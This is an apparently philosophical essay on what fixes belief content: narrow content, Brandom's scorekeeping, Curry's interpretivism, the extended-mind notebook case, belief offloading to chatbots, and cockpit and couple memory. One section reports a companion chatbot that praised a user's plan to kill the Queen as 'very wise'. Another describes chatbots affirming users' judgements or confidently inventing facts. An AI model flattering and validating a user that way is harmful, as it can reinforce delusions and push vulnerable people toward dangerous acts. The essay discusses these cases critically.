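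Jerry Fodor gave the most influential argument for narrow content in 1987. He argued that people act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires, and that what a thing has the power to cause depends only on how it is in itself. An astronaut who can lift a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than I am if I can't do so on Earth, because we would have to compare our lifting in the same place. Likewise, the two patients would do the same things if they were in the same place. Since their wide contents differ, Fodor concluded that the content that explains their behaviour must be narrow.

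Another argument comes from Saul Kripke's story about Pierre, who grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English there without translating, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty. He never realizes that the two names refer to the same city. The wide contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but he has not reasoned badly. One explanation is that the beliefs have different narrow contents, so from his point of view there is no contradiction.

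It is difficult to say what a narrow content is. If it is a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", then "liquid" and "lakes" may have wide contents too. Fodor proposed instead that it is a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes a person's surroundings and returns a wide content. Let *n* be the narrow content that the two patients share. Then:

*n*(community that uses "arthritis" only for joints) = that he has arthritis in his thigh

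*n*(community that uses "arthritis" more widely) = that he has tharthritis in his thigh

The relevant community is the one where he learned the word. If the patient moved to the other community overnight, he would at first still think, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh.

Burge rejects Fodor's claim about causal powers. His example is an organ just like a heart, except that its function is to pump waste. A surgeon might be able to swap the two successfully, but it would still be reasonable to treat them as different kinds of organ, because we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

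Even if *n* exists, the patient and his doctor do not disagree about it. By itself *n* is neither true nor false, just as the hare's pair of conditional chances is not yet its fitness. It yields something the doctor could deny only when combined with a community. So narrow content may explain why the patient and his counterpart both point to their thighs, but when the patient's wife says that he thinks he has arthritis there, she reports a wide content. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, proposes a similar division, in which psychologists describe what they want to explain in wide terms and explain it by states identified narrowly. Philosophers still disagree about whether narrow content is worth having. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have argued that every version of the view that narrow content exists is either false or pointless. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in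 *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, call this thesis bold.

### Brandom: belief as a standing among speakers

Burge's argument concerns which belief a person has. Robert Brandom thinks that other people also matter to what believing is. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* he describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each participant keeps track of what everyone, herself included, is committed and entitled to. A remark changes this score. Brandom replaces beliefs as inner states with commitments that people undertake and can be asked to justify. A commitment's place in reasoning, including what counts as evidence for it, distinguishes it from other commitments.

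Suppose Priya tells Leo on a Tuesday that the library is open this afternoon, because it always opens on Tuesdays. Leo now counts her as committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that she could return a book there today. He also counts her as entitled to the claim. Then he points out that today is a public holiday. Priya is still committed to the claim, but she is no longer entitled to it unless she can answer him. She might take it back, or reply that she saw a notice this morning saying the library would open for students with exams.

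| What has happened | Does Leo count Priya as committed? | Does Leo count her as entitled? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya says the library is open because it is Tuesday | Yes | Yes |
| Leo points out that it is a public holiday | Yes | No |
| Priya mentions the notice | Yes | Yes |

The last row is natural enough, but it may be a problem for Brandom. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, gives a similar example about a bird called Tweety. We conclude that Tweety can fly, lose our entitlement to that conclusion when we learn that he is a penguin, and regain it when we learn that he has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account allows people to lose entitlement but not to regain it. If so, the account needs repair, though this doesn't seem to threaten the idea that believing is a standing.

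On this view, a belief is much more like Ines's office of treasurer than a functional state is. If Priya had hung up before Leo mentioned the holiday, her standing with him would have changed without any change in her. But Priya is still the believer. Leo keeps the score, and he can attribute a commitment to her without sharing it.

Lying makes it harder to identify belief with such a standing. If Priya knows that the library is shut but tells Leo it is open, to send him on a pointless walk, she commits herself to its being open without believing that it is. Brandom can point out that she acts on a different commitment when she stays at home. But then her conduct is evidence of what she believes even if nobody is keeping score, and a dispositionalist would say that we need nothing more to attribute the belief to her.

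Some evidence suggests that people use "believe" for something like a social standing only part of the time. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra argues that we have two everyday concepts of belief. We use one to keep track of what people take to be true, and the other for beliefs that signal who someone is and that members of a group hold one another to. He cites an experiment in which people filled a gap in a story with either "thinks" or "believes". In each version the character's thought was that aspirin was not a cure, but participants were much more likely to choose "believes" when the character's reason was religious. Group members may treat giving up such a belief as disloyalty, unlike changing one's mind about where one left a marble. This doesn't test Brandom's theory directly, because his commitments are not signals of group membership, but it does suggest that a theory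 of belief as standing will fit some of our talk of belief better than the rest.

### Curry: belief and colour

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Devin Curry (2021) distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life, which he calls attitudes of belief, from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He argues that either can occur without the other, much as the colours we see don't always match the way surfaces reflect light.

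Two surfaces can reflect light differently and look exactly the same colour. One surface can also look different to different people. When a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet in the 2010s, about 60 per cent of people saw white and gold stripes and about 30 per cent saw blue and black. Some philosophers conclude that colour depends on a relation between objects and those who see them, just as whether something is nutritious depends on who eats it, since wood is food for termites but not for us.

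Curry gives an example in which three people share a belief but differ in their inner states. Mo, a barista, is pouring coffee for Delia, who is with her three-year-old son Roger. Mo represents the coffee as a French roast from Guatemala at 196 °F. Delia, who is thinking about work, represents it as a dark roast that is hot enough to warn her son about. Roger calls anything one can drink from a mug "coffee" and has no idea that there are different kinds. He is also the only one likely to conclude that every glass in the café is full of something scary. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug, although their brains, the representations they process and even their overall dispositions differ.

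Curry argues that the same inner state can go with different beliefs, and he first appeals to Putnam's argument. If people with matching brains in different surroundings can have different beliefs, a belief is not just a brain state. His other example is Ella, who feels no joy and says she wants to die. Brown, who usually takes people at their word, thinks Ella believes that she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible for humans, so he thinks she is confused about what she believes. Both men know all of Ella's dispositions and predict people's behavior equally well. Curry concludes that she believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones.

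On Curry's own account, a form of interpretivism, to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions that someone who attributes beliefs would recognize as taking the world to be that way. He thinks these patterns and the ability to recognize them evolved together, because people who could recognize the patterns knew whom to trust with food and children, and people with recognizable patterns were more likely to be trusted. The inner states may have existed long before, helping animals find their way around.

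The café example is weaker than it looks, because a functionalist can describe the role of believing that there is hot coffee in the mug broadly enough to cover Mo, Delia and Roger. Curry replies that something must then determine which dispositions count. Delia's tendency to blow on her coffee is part of her belief, but her tendency to sneeze when she puts the mug down near daisies is not. He thinks that only the practice of attributing beliefs can make this distinction without bringing back inner states or biological purposes. But even if our practice determines what counts as a belief, it doesn't follow that beliefs depend on us. Astronomers decided what counts as a planet, but Jupiter would have the same size and orbit if there had never been any astronomers.

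So the relativism rests mainly on Ella, and Curry stipulates much of her case. Jones predicts people's behaviour as well as Brown does, but a theory can predict well and still be wrong. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict eclipses. Curry acknowledges that Dennett would say there is no fact about what Ella believes, and that Davidson would say two interpreters who knew all the same facts could not rationally disagree. He says that his distinction between attitudes and inner states survives on any of these views, because Ella's inner states do not settle what she believes on any of them. This is true of the views he lists, but he gives a functionalist who thinks Jones is simply mistaken little reason to change her mind.

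### Alone for good

Suppose the castaway never meets anyone again. Before the shipwreck, a doctor told her she had arthritis in her knee. She still blames it on damp mornings, and she covers her firewood when the sky darkens because she expects rain. If believing depends on other people, it may seem that she will lose these beliefs, perhaps when the last person who remembers her dies.

Burge's argument has no such consequence. He remarks that his patient could have dropped dead just after first telling the doctor of his fear, so what the patient believed cannot depend on any later contact. The castaway can still have beliefs about arthritis because she learned the word from people who used it for a disease of the joints. Her thoughts might change if she joined a community that used the word differently. Burge suggests that if Oscar moved to Twin Earth, his thoughts about water would gradually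 become thoughts about XYZ without his noticing. But the island has no other speakers whose usage could replace the one she learned.

A follower of Brandom could accept that the castaway stops believing, because a standing needs someone to recognize it. Ines could hardly remain treasurer if the club and all its members were gone. But the castaway still covers her firewood for a reason, so it is hard to accept that she has no beliefs. A better answer is that she can keep score on herself. If she has told herself that the stream dries up in August and finds it running, she can challenge her own claim and withdraw it. Even with nobody to correct her, what seems right to her may be wrong, because she learned the rules from other people and can still break them without noticing, as the patient did before he spoke to his doctor. Brandom's follower could also say that commitments outlast the people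 who recognized them, as a promise to a friend may still bind after the friend has died.

Curry can give similar answers. He counts the believer among those who can attribute beliefs to her, so the castaway may recognize her own pattern of dispositions. He also says that attitudes of belief require "at least historical" attributors, and there were many before the shipwreck. Finally, his definition refers to what an attributor *would* recognize, and a visitor would easily recognize that she expects rain.

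This last answer may count too many creatures as believers. If it is enough that somebody would recognize the pattern, then a creature whose species had never attributed a belief to anyone could also have attitudes of belief, and Curry denies that such creatures could have evolved them. He does better to rely on history or on the castaway's view of herself. But then she needs other people only for what they gave her before she was alone, and someone who thinks that belief requires their continued presence will need a different argument.

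## A man who keeps his memories in a notebook, and people who reason with a chatbot

The castaway's beliefs about arthritis depend on other people only through what she learned from them years ago. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a belief can also depend on something a person is using now, and that this thing can be part of the belief.

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, but the belief became occurrent, meaning that she was thinking of it, only when she decided to go out. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there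 too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

### Like roles, like treatment

"The Extended Mind" begins its argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place.

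Clark and Chalmers ask us to imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. We would count what the implant does as part of her thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her skull. The general rule, which philosophers usually call the parity principle, is that we should count a process outside someone's head as part of her thinking if we would count it inside her head.

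This concerns processes, so someone could accept it and still hold that beliefs are in the brain. Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, considers the step from processes to particular beliefs more contentious. That step runs roughly as follows.

1. What makes a piece of information one of someone's standing beliefs is the role it plays in guiding her thoughts and actions.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory of the address plays for her.
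3. Being inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
4. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while the notebook is shut.

One could say instead that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation adds an unnecessary step. We do not explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address, and Otto uses his notebook as routinely as she uses her memory.

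That is fair while everything goes well. But if Otto leaves the notebook in a café, he goes back for it, and if the street is dark, he looks for a lamp to read by. We need his beliefs about the notebook to explain these actions, so the extra step explains more than Clark and Chalmers suggest. Otto could still have a belief about the museum as well.

Not everything that a person can look up counts as something she believes. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

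1. He rarely acts on matters that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception. They also allow that cases with only some of these features may have no definite answer.

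Otto can still have beliefs when he can't read his notebook in the shower, just as we say Inga still has hers when she is asleep or very drunk and can't use her memory. It also doesn't matter that Otto takes longer. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She recalls the address slowly, but she clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They also reply to what may seem a more important difference, that Otto has to look at something whereas Inga just remembers. The robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they argue that this odd way of remembering would not stop a creature from having beliefs.

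### Otto is still the believer

Twin Otto is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so Clark and Chalmers say he believes the museum is on 51st Street. Burge's two patients say and do the same things, which invites the objection that the difference between their beliefs explains nothing about their behaviour. That objection doesn't apply to Otto and his twin, because they walk to different streets.

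If this is right, Otto's belief has a wide realization. Its core would be the ink on the page, which would make it what Wilson calls radically wide, like the realization of withdrawing money with a slip. But Otto, not the notebook, has the belief. He is the one who wants to see an exhibition, and he is the one who is right about the museum's location when it turns out to be on 53rd Street.

Clark and Chalmers go further and suggest that Otto himself is a combination of a human body and a notebook. They argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who he is, so if some of them are in the notebook, the notebook is part of him too. Denying this, they say, would reduce him to whatever he is thinking at the moment. Their conclusion does not follow, because being a father may be central to who a man is without his daughter being part of him. One can agree that the notebook helps realize Otto's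 belief and still think that Otto ends at his skin, just as the snow helps realize the hare's fitness without being part of the hare. On either view the belief is Otto's, and the disagreement is about whether the notebook is part of him.

### Does using something make it part of a mind?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of someone's mind from her close connection with it, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected with the muscle but are not part of it.

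Clark and Chalmers never say that the notebook believes anything, so they need not say that the pencil thinks, and the joke does not count against their view. The example of the muscle is better, because it concerns whether one thing is part of another. But the argument about Otto does not rely on connection alone. It relies on the claim that the entry plays the role of a belief, which the entry could not do without the connection.

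In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they agree that its defenders must say when thinking spreads over a closely connected system. They propose that it does so only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means. It is doubtful that Otto and his notebook do this together. If Otto finds the museum on another street, he crosses out the old address, and he alone seems to take responsibility for the correction.

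Adams and Aizawa also object that thinking must involve content that does not derive from convention. The marks "53rd" mean what they do because people agreed to use them that way, whereas nobody agreed on what any pattern of nerve cells should mean. Clark replied that people can think by picturing the overlapping circles that stand for sets in mathematics, and that the meaning of the overlap is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that a convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not why a mental image is about those circles. People could not have pictured cars before there were cars, but this does not make the content of a mental picture of a car conventional.

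This is a good answer about the circles, but it does not exclude Otto. Adams and Aizawa say it is unclear how much of a mental state must have non-conventional content. The total realization of Otto's belief includes his understanding of what he reads, so it has some such content even if the ink does not. Their case therefore depends more on their claim that brains and tools work so differently that no actual thinking extends beyond the brain. Piredda (2017) points out in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept such extension as logically possible.

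### Directory enquiries and the limits of memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends the rival view that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but the tools remain outside the mind. He points out that one thing can depend on another without including it. Historians need to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

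Rupert then imagines that Otto always rings directory enquiries when he needs a phone number. Otto gets through easily and accepts whatever the operator tells him. If Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions are enough for belief, Otto already has a true belief about the phone number of everybody in the directory, including people he has never heard of. Rupert finds this absurd. The fourth condition would avoid this result, because Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto, so if that is what makes an entry a belief, the boundary between Otto and his surroundings matters after all, and it seems more natural to call the notebook a tool.

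Clark and Chalmers could keep the fourth condition and admit that Otto's brain has a special place in the system, just as the heart does in the circulation of the blood, even though blood pressure also depends on the arterioles. Rupert accepts that this answer is consistent, but he thinks it leaves too little reason to prefer the extended mind to the simpler view that Otto only uses a notebook.

Rupert's other main objection is that human memory works differently from a notebook. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but they can keep track of long conversations, perhaps by holding a few cues that quickly lead them to larger structures in long-term memory. Someone who tried to do this on paper would have to search her notes while the other person waited. He concludes that psychologists would gain little by treating notebooks and human memory as one kind of thing.

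The example of conversation is a reply to the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who thinks that working memory, which people use for complex tasks such as conversation, is partly external. The example is less relevant to Otto, who uses his notebook to store addresses. But the general objection still applies to Clark and Chalmers, because they say that counting Otto's entry as a belief would make the notion of belief more useful in explanation. Clark suggests that a single theory of how information is stored, transformed and retrieved might cover both notebooks and brains. Adams and Aizawa reply that DVD players and digital cameras process information too, and that Clark has not identified any interesting regularity that brains and tools share.

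How serious this is for Otto depends on how finely we describe the role of a belief. If only something that works in detail like human memory can store beliefs, a Martian whose memory works differently has none, which is the result functionalists wanted to avoid. Lewis's platitudes do not include the fact that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and the notebook entry fits the platitudes closely enough. Rupert gives psychologists a good reason not to study notebooks and memories together, but he does not show that Otto's friends are wrong when they say he knows where the museum is.

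### Chail and Sarai

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) extends the idea to chatbots and to false beliefs. Her main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Jallianwala Bagh in 1919, and he believed he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. After his arrest, assessors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court sentenced him for treason.

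In the weeks before, Chail had discussed his plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. It called his plan "very wise", and when he thought of acting early, it told him the plan was still viable. He asked whether it still loved him, and it assured him that it did.

Osler argues that Chail's delusion was distributed across him and his chatbot, Sarai. Following other researchers, she treats this as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as how easily someone can use a tool, how much they trust it and how closely it is tailored to them. Chail had Sarai on his phone, it responded to what he had told it, and he seems to have relied on its replies. A journal could have stored his plan too, but Sarai also seemed to be someone who agreed with him. Osler says a chatbot can be both a tool for thinking and a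 "quasi-Other", something people treat like another person even if they know it is not one.

Osler thinks agreement matters because people use one another to check what is real. If she hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot can seem to offer the same check, but it usually has only the user's account to rely on. If someone asks how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, the chatbot may suggest talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer, without asking whether the vault exists. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have helped lead Chail to act on his delusion, since psychiatrists have long observed that patients often do not act on their delusions. This may be true, but we can't tell from one case what he would have done without the chatbot.

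Sometimes the error comes from the chatbot instead. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. One day it includes a museum that doesn't exist and shows him a generated picture of himself there. He then seems to remember the museum and searches Manhattan for it. In such cases Osler attributes the hallucination to the whole process that links the user and the chatbot. But a process can lead to a mistake without being mistaken about anything. Otto is the one who thinks he has been to the museum, as Chail was the one who thought he was an assassin. Osler says she is not attributing human psychology to the chatbot, and that people who reject her framework can still accept much of what she says about the harm. They could describe Sarai simply as a cause that kept acting on Chail for weeks.

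### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes more ordinary cases. People offload a mental task when they use their body or surroundings to make it easier, for example by saving passwords on a computer. Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading as using something outside oneself, intentionally or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief.

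In one of their examples (names added), Hana asks a chatbot to help her write to her partner Joel about something he has done. The chatbot drafts a message, but it also tells her that her frustration is justified and that Joel was inconsiderate. Getting help with the wording is ordinary offloading. Hana's case becomes belief offloading if it meets three conditions.

1. Dependence: Hana comes to believe that Joel does not respect her partly because of what the chatbot told her.
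2. Commitment or action: she reasons from this belief or acts on it, perhaps by starting an argument.
3. Sustained conformity: her later thoughts and actions continue to fit what the chatbot told her.

The formal definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues also say that the first two may be enough, and that each can hold to varying degrees. The third is therefore better understood as a sign of how far the offloading has gone. They distinguish belief offloading from delegation, in which a person asks a chatbot for the arguments on each side and then makes up her own mind. They also identify several types of belief offloading, which can overlap.

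| Type | How it would look in Hana's case |
|---|---|
| Basic | She takes the belief about Joel directly from the chatbot |
| Non-basic | She infers from that belief that Joel will not keep a promise |
| Intentional | She asks the chatbot to judge Joel's behaviour |
| Unintentional | She asks only for help with wording, and the judgement influences her anyway |
| Assisted | She questions the chatbot's reasons before she accepts its view |
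| Automated | She accepts its conclusion as it stands |
| Local | Only her belief about this incident changes |
| Network-level | Her beliefs about Joel's friends and their future together change too |

Guingrich and colleagues present belief offloading as a case of the extended mind, in which parts of the belief move into the chatbot. But by their third condition, Hana has made the belief part of her own system of beliefs, which suggests that it is in her and not in the chatbot. She can leave the judging to a chatbot and still hold the belief herself, just as a man who pays an accountant to work out his tax bill still owes the tax. Another of their examples, someone who keeps a belief only because a chatbot goes on affirming it, is closer to Otto's case.

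### Otto's conditions and the chatbot

Whether Hana's chatbot could have the same role as Otto's notebook depends on how she uses it. To meet the condition of constant use, she would have to consult it before almost every decision about Joel. Some people may do this, but someone who asks for advice twice a year does not. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail several of their conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on it and trusting of it.

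Hana can easily reach the chatbot on her phone, but she may not get the same information each time. Otto's notebook entry stays the same until somebody changes it. The chatbot generates its answer when she asks, so the answer may vary with her wording or change after an update. Osler describes a version of her chatbot-using Otto whose saved conversations move behind a paywall. From then on, the chatbot gives him a generic list of popular places, and he keeps following the list as if it were his own.

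Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should not automatically accept what a chatbot tells them, because chatbots are often confidently wrong. They conclude that someone who uses a chatbot well merely consults it. If so, the condition of automatic acceptance has the odd result that the careless user is closer to Otto than the careful one. Some evidence suggests that trust makes people less careful. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, cited by Margondai and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey did not examine what they came to believe.

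A newly generated answer cannot meet the condition of past acceptance, because Hana has never seen it before. Without this condition, if Hana accepts whatever the chatbot tells her, she already believes every answer it would give. This is worse than the problem of directory enquiries, because if the chatbot's answer depends on how she words the question, she may believe both that Joel respects her and that he does not. Her saved conversations are better candidates for being part of what she believes. If she concluded in March that Joel does not respect her, and the chatbot saved this conclusion and shows it to her in June, the record exists because she accepted it.

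Twin Otto's notebook is wrong too, but he made that mistake himself. A chatbot can add errors that Hana never accepted, and it can give her reasons to change her mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people may store someone's beliefs, and suggest that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. But if the waiter talks her into liking something else, he has changed her tastes rather than stored them. A chatbot can do both in one conversation, so we have to decide for each exchange whether it is storing Hana's belief or changing it.

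### Who believes that Joel does not respect Hana?

Suppose that a month after the first message, Hana believes that Joel does not respect her. She may have this belief on her own, with the chatbot only as its cause. Or the belief may be hers, but partly realized in the chatbot, as Otto's is in his notebook. It is also possible that Hana and the chatbot believe it as a pair. (Whether the chatbot believes anything by itself is a separate question.)

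One test would be to take the chatbot away from Hana for a week. If she is still cold towards Joel, takes his lateness as another sign of disrespect and can say why she thinks so, the chatbot is best regarded as a cause of her belief. She believes what it told her as she might believe something a friend told her. This is also the most likely outcome if she has met the third condition for belief offloading.

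Margondai and colleagues report a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) of what people retain after working with a chatbot. Fifty-four participants wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no help. After the first session, 83 per cent of the chatbot users could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. The study has not been peer reviewed, and a published comment has criticized its analysis. Moreover, someone can forget every sentence of her essay and still believe its conclusion. A better test of Hana's case would have some participants form an opinion with a chatbot while others read the same arguments on paper. A week later, researchers could compare what the two groups inferred and chose without the chatbot or the paper.

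Suppose instead that Hana has no settled view of Joel without her phone, but that as soon as she opens the saved conversation, she acts on its conclusion without going through the reasons again. This would make her more like Otto. We would have stronger evidence of the likeness if somebody secretly changed the record to say that Joel respects her, and she then treated him warmly without noticing the change. Rupert could still say that she forms a new belief whenever she reads the record. Her reaction might help to decide, since we would expect her to treat what it says as a reminder if she already believes it and as news if she doesn't. But people are sometimes surprised by their own memories, so her reaction would not be conclusive.

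For the pair, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that a person and an AI system can form a single "coupled epistemic unit", in which each constrains the other. They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much one can learn about one side's decisions from the other's. If *h* is Hana's answer to a yes-or-no question and *c* is the chatbot's, this is

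I(H; C) = Σ p(h, c) log₂ [p(h, c) / (p(h) p(c))]

where the sum is over the four possible pairs of answers. If each says yes half the time and they always agree, the result is 1 bit. If they agree nine times out of ten, it is about 0.53, and if their answers are unrelated, it is 0.

But high mutual information would not show that the pair believes anything. It would be just as high if Hana copied her answers from the chatbot, or if both took their answers from the same newspaper. Nobody thinks a weather forecast and pedestrians share a belief, even though the forecast has high mutual information with the number of people carrying umbrellas.

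Better evidence would be a view that explains what Hana and the chatbot do together but that she does not hold herself. Suppose that the chatbot also answers some of Joel's messages for her. Its messages and her behaviour might consistently fit the view that Joel is unreliable about money, although Hana would sincerely deny thinking this. If Joel then proved that he had paid a bill, and both her behaviour and the chatbot's messages changed in response, there would be some reason to attribute the belief to the pair. Nothing like this happens in the original example, where Hana sends the message and starts the argument, and is the one who has to answer if Joel asks why she thinks he does not respect her.

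## A cockpit crew and couples who remember together

Everything Hana and her chatbot did can be explained without attributing a belief to the pair. An airline crew may be a better candidate, because its members and instruments together do a job that nobody does alone. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins (1995) argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds the crew needs for landing, and that much of this remembering happens outside the pilots' heads. Hutchins is a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, and he had observed crews on more than 100 flights. His account is simplified and based on an airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

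### From the weight of the aircraft to the flap handle

An airliner's wings are designed for high speeds and give too little lift at low ones. Before landing, the crew changes the wings' shape in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum speed, and flying any slower brings the aircraft dangerously close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing lift. But extending the panels at high speed strains them, so the crew has to make each change close to the right speed. The right speeds vary between flights because they depend on the aircraft's weight.

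Suppose Marta is flying the aircraft while Paul handles the radio and the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, Paul sees on a display that the aircraft weighs 121,600 pounds, and he opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with no slats or flaps, 177 with slats only, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. Paul puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and Marta repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial.

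Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft begins to slow. When the needle on her dial nears the marker at 227, Marta calls for the slats, and Paul moves a handle to the label that matches her words. They do the same for the flaps as the needle approaches the later markers. On the final approach, each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they match. At 500 feet, Paul tells Marta how far they are from the target speed, saying "plus four" if they are four knots too fast.

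Paul must also speak up whenever their speed is more than five knots off the target. He could check this by subtraction, but another marker on the dial shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. As long as the needle points to any part of the base, the speed is close enough. Hutchins says the designers never anticipated this use of the marker.

### Who remembers 177 knots?

Following one of these speeds through the cockpit shows how little of the work depends on a pilot's memory.

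| Step | What carries the speed | What a pilot has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Paul selects the card | Print, next to the matching weight | Nothing about the speed, since he only matches two weights |
| Paul reads the speed aloud | Spoken words | The number, for a moment |
| Both pilots set their markers | A position on each dial | The number, until the marker is in place |
| The aircraft continues its descent | The markers and the card | Nothing, though either pilot may remember the number |
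| The aircraft slows to 177 knots | The gap between needle and marker | Which wing setting the marker stands for |

The markers let Marta see whether a needle is near one of them, but they do not improve her memory for speeds. Hutchins therefore thinks it is a mistake to describe them as memory aids, as people often do. He calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the system creates an internal representation, keeps it, and later uses it to organize what happens.

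Suppose both pilots have forgotten the number 177 by the time they need it. They will still extend the flaps at the right moment. So if anyone or anything remembered the speed in the meantime, either the cockpit did, or the pilots did in the way Otto remembers addresses.

Hutchins's standard for memory is easy to meet. If a woman sets her alarm for seven, her bedroom stores a representation overnight that gets her up in the morning, but few people would conclude that the bedroom has a mind. Hutchins may not need the cockpit to have one either. He explains how a cockpit matches wing settings to speeds by describing what each part contributes, much as Cummins explains what an assembly line can do. Relative to that explanation, the marker's function is to store a speed. That function is a good reason to study the whole cockpit, since even a complete theory of human memory would leave out the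 card and the markers, but it does not make the stored speed a mental state of the cockpit.

### Two ways for a group to remember

Robert Wilson, in *Group-level Cognizing, Collaborative Remembering, and Individuals*, distinguishes two claims about people who remember together. According to the group mind hypothesis, groups can have minds in something like the way individuals do. According to the social manifestation thesis, individuals have some mental properties that appear only when they are part of a certain kind of group. On the second view, only individuals remember, but the group helps to realize their remembering rather than just triggering it or serving as a background condition. Wilson compares this to being married, which is true of a person only because of someone else.

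His example is two people recalling something that happened a year ago. Neither can recall all of it, so each tells part of the story and adjusts it to what the other says. We can say that two people are remembering, each with the other's help, or that the pair is remembering. Wilson thinks the first description better fits much of what social scientists have written about group minds. The biologist David Sloan Wilson disagrees and argues that groups can evolve into units that remember, learn and make decisions.

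Since both descriptions fit the pair's conversation, a defender of group minds has to find something that the social manifestation thesis can't explain. The thesis can still be applied to a cockpit whose pilots have both forgotten the speed, even though no individual seems to remember it. One can treat Marta and Paul like Otto and say that each remembers the speed by means of the dial.

The example also fits the group mind hypothesis badly, because that hypothesis is about groups of organisms, while the speed is stored in cards and markers that a pilot flying alone could use in the same way. Marta and Paul make the system more reliable by checking each other's work, but the speed would stay on the dial without a second pilot. The cockpit is therefore better evidence that remembering can be spread across people and instruments than that a crew has a mind.

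### Couples and strangers

Two people who have only each other's memories to rely on are a better test. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, suggest that couples share a "transactive memory", a system for storing and finding information. Each partner knows some things in detail and knows roughly what the other knows. A man who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a power cut by asking his wife, if she keeps track of such things.

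The experimenters recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partners, and the rest worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Every pair studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined word or phrase to remember, such as the name of a Japanese melon liqueur. The seven topics were science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. In some pairs, the experimenters made each person responsible for particular topics, following a division that an earlier participant had reported. The other pairs received no such instruction.

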